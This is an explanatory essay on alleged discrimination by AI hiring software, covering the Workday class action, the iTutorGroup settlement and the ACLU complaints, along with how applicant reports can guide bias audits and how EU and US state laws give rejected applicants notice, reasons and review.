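In the best-known complaint about AI hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleged that companies using its hiring tools had rejected all of his more than 100 job applications, some within hours. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, explains how race could have affected the decisions without anyone recording it. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

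How suspicious Mobley's 100 rejections are depends on how competitive the jobs were. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had those odds of an offer, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. If he was applying for jobs where one applicant in 50 gets an offer, it would be about 13%. Neither he nor a court could choose between these figures without knowing a good deal about the jobs. Even a very unlikely streak would not show whether race, age, a gap in his record or something else had caused it.

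The speed of the rejections is evidence of automation, but not of bias. A recruiter is unlikely to have reviewed an application that arrived in the middle of the night and was rejected an hour later, but an unbiased filter would be just as fast as a biased one.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the lawsuit against Workday to continue on the theory of disparate impact but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of advancing and rejecting candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). Four more plaintiffs over 40 joined Mobley, and they also allege that they submitted hundreds of applications and got almost no interviews (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order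 Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*).

That order, from May 2025, let Mobley's lawyers invite other people over 40 to join the age claim. People have to opt in to a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. The standard for this early step is low. Judge Lin decided that the plaintiffs could use common evidence to argue whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, and she left Workday free to challenge the grouping later. In June 2026, she also let claims under California law proceed. That September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which would include everyone affected without requiring them to opt in.

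Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It opposed the new classes and asked the judge to break up the age group. It mainly argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. Customers choose whether to switch on each feature, and Workday says employers make the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records Workday handed over contain no ages.

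One of Workday's arguments comes close to testing whether applicants' reports can reveal anything about software. The plaintiffs' declarations name 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. If the AI were harming applicants, one might expect worse results at the employers that had enabled it.

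But the comparison can't show much in either direction, because people joined the lawsuit over being turned down. If 5% of older applicants get an interview without the AI and 3% get one with it, nearly everyone in both groups is still turned down, and their declarations would look the same. The difference would appear only in records that include the applicants who got interviews.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools are biased, and no US court appears to have found bias in any other AI hiring system. More than three years after Mobley complained, the parties are still arguing about who was scored. Unlike a survey, his complaint gave his lawyers the legal power to demand records, but those records did not include applicants' ages.

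### Barriers that applicants can see

Complaints have worked much better when applicants could see that something had gone wrong. In the case that led to the first US government settlement over automated hiring discrimination, an applicant had in effect run her own correspondence test. iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, rejected her application. She applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle.

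That software applied a crude rule, and a model that shifted older applicants' scores slightly would have been much harder to catch with two applications. Still, the applicant changed one fact and saw the result change, which is far stronger evidence of bias than a low fairness rating.

Disabled applicants can often see a barrier directly. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and its video interview supplier, HireVue, on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit in a seasonal role and was seeking promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning for an automated video interview, Intuit refused, and she was turned down with feedback advising her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied the claims, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI to assess the interview.

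If HireVue is right about that, the complaint was wrong about the technology but could still be right about the barrier, because an interview without usable captions disadvantages a deaf person however it is scored. An auditor would need the company's records to check what technology was used, but could check the captions by trying the interview.

The ACLU's 2024 complaint to the FTC about Aon, a consulting company that sells hiring tests, depends less on what any applicant saw. The ACLU argued that Aon had deceptively marketed its products as free of bias. One product, a personality test, measures traits such as positivity, emotional awareness and liveliness, which the ACLU said could screen out autistic people and people with depression or anxiety. Aon said that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines. The ACLU also filed a discrimination charge with the EEOC on behalf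 of an autistic applicant who had taken Aon's tests. The applicant could report the questions, and specialists could recognise how closely they resembled those used in diagnosis.

New York's audits leave out disability, but including it would not help much with rare conditions. Suppose three of the 300 applicants in the running example are deaf and the video interview makes it impossible for them to pass. The system passes 45% of applicants overall, so a fair system would reject all three about 17% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55), and no significance test would flag that result. A single applicant's report that the interview had no captions would identify the problem. The strongest argument for listening to applicants is that they can describe obstacles that affect too few people to show up in a selection rate.

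Research on other kinds of software supports this. In a 2021 paper, Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for cases in which ordinary users find and investigate harmful behaviour that formal audits had missed. A well-known example began in 2020, when a Twitter user noticed that the site's automatic preview kept cropping a photo to show him and not his Black colleague. Other people posted pairs of faces to see which the software would choose. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it and found none. After the complaints it measured again, found a modest difference in favour of white faces, and largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

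In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining software that detects toxic comments. The participants found problems that experts had already reported. Their knowledge of the language also helped them find others that had received little attention, such as the software's tendency to flag slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed.

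Job applicants see less of a system's behavior than either group did. Twitter's users could post as many test photos as they liked and compare results in public, and Lam's participants could see thousands of the software's decisions. An applicant usually gets one decision, so she can notice a missing caption but would need an auditor to test a suspicion about scores.

### From a report to an audit

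A useful complaint form would collect facts that someone can check. These would be the employer, the position, the times of the application and the reply, any notice about AI, any reason given, any accommodation requested, and what went wrong. Applicants could also give their race, sex, age or disability, and let the auditor find their applications in the employer's records.

Different reports call for different checks:

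| An applicant reports | The auditor looks up | The auditor then tests |
|---|---|---|
| A rejection at 2 a.m., an hour after she applied | Her score, and whether anyone opened the application | Selection rates for everyone who applied for that position |
| A rejection for lacking a licence that she holds | What the software extracted from her résumé | How often it misses licences, by group |
| Success on a second try with a later graduation year | Both applications and both scores | Other résumés with only the year changed |
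| A video interview that failed to understand her | The recording and the transcript | Transcription errors for people with similar speech |

Matching a report to its record shows whether the software scored this person at all, the question that has delayed the Workday case. In the running example, the auditor would then have to retrieve the decisions on all 300 applicants, not just those who complained, and calculate the impact ratio from them. The ratio would be the same whether two people had complained or 200. False reports from an angry group could waste her time without changing the result.

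Audits should also not start only from applicants' reports, because some biased systems give applicants nothing to notice. Suppose an auditor can examine 100 positions in a year. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten, so she could expect to find about ten biased systems by choosing all 100 at random. If reports with concrete details were right one time in four, she could instead examine 60 reported positions and 40 random ones, and expect to find about 15 biased systems among the reported positions and four among the random ones. The random positions are still worth examining because they provide the only evidence of how much bias the reports miss.

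Appeals can provide another measure, the share of each group's rejections that reviewers overturn. Unlike an impact ratio, this reversal rate takes account of who was qualified, because reviewers have to judge that. If reviewers in the running example overturned 10 of the 100 rejections of white applicants and 20 of the 65 rejections of Black applicants, the reversal rates would be 10% and 31%, and 55% of each group would then have passed. An auditor would need only about 55 reviews from each group to reliably detect a difference in reversal rates that large, though someone would have to read each application carefully.

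Reversal rates are misleading if they cover only people who appeal. The next table shows a fair system that wrongly rejects the same share of each group.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongly rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Appealed | 40 | 10 |
| Reversed on appeal | 10 | 5 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reversals as a share of rejections | 10% | 10% |

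Here Black applicants appeal only when they have a strong case, perhaps because they expect less from the process, so the system looks twice as bad for them. The opposite pattern could hide real bias. The auditor can avoid this problem by having reviewers examine a random sample of all rejections, appealed or not. The reviewers should not see the software's score, since people tend to defer to it, and preferably not the applicant's name. Even then, a reviewer with the same biases as the model will uphold its mistakes.

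### What the law gives applicants

Learning from complaints depends on applicants being able to find out that software judged them, get a reason, and reach someone who can act. Their rights to do this vary a good deal from place to place.

| Law | Notice that AI is in use | Reasons for a decision | Human review | Where to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes, for fully automated decisions | National data protection authority |
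| EU AI Act, once its hiring rules apply | Yes | Yes | No individual right | National market surveillance authority |
| New York City | Yes | No | The applicant may ask, but the employer may refuse | DCWP |
| Illinois | Yes, though the details await final rules | No | No | State human rights department |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Yes | No | No | State human rights commission, for discrimination |

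The European rights are the strongest on paper, but the GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. An employer can avoid them by having a recruiter make a real decision, and may try to do so by having a recruiter just click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hiring vendor's "do not recommend" could count, though the case was not about jobs. In 2025, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data.

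The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which should normally include a score. If enough applicants for one job requested and pooled their scores, an auditor would have some of the records she would otherwise need from the vendor. These applicants would be volunteers, so she could not assume that their average score matched the average for all applicants.

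The AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It requires employers to tell applicants when they use such a system and, if a decision significantly affects an applicant, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

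US states have been quicker to require notice than explanation. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, which could affect a system that favours applicants who live nearby. The law requires notice to "employees", and the state has postponed the rules on how and when to give it.

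Connecticut's law, SB 5, will require a detailed notice about the tool, the data and where the data came from. According to Washington Legal Foundation, the final version dropped an earlier requirement that employers state the core reasons for a rejection. The law does bar employers from citing the AI as a defense against a discrimination claim. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, says this part took effect in October 2026, a year before the notice requirement. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for at least four years. That could matter as much as any notice, because an auditor can't match a complaint to a record the employer has deleted.

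The federal government has retreated from enforcing civil rights law on the basis of disparate impact. In April 2024, the EEOC and other agencies said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that existing law covered automated systems, including those that discriminate because of unrepresentative data. A year later, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone.

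Most claims about AI screening allege disparate impact, since a model has no intentions and the applicant rarely has evidence of anyone else's. A rejected applicant can still file a charge with the EEOC, and normally has to before suing under Title VII, but the agency is unlikely to request the employer's records. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying civil rights law to hiring software, defends the agency's older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal test for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires. For now, private plaintiffs and state agencies will mostly have to enforce that test themselves.

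In another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the plaintiffs argue that a vendor's scores on job applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that covers credit files and background checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If the court agrees, an employer would have to show an applicant the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute any errors.
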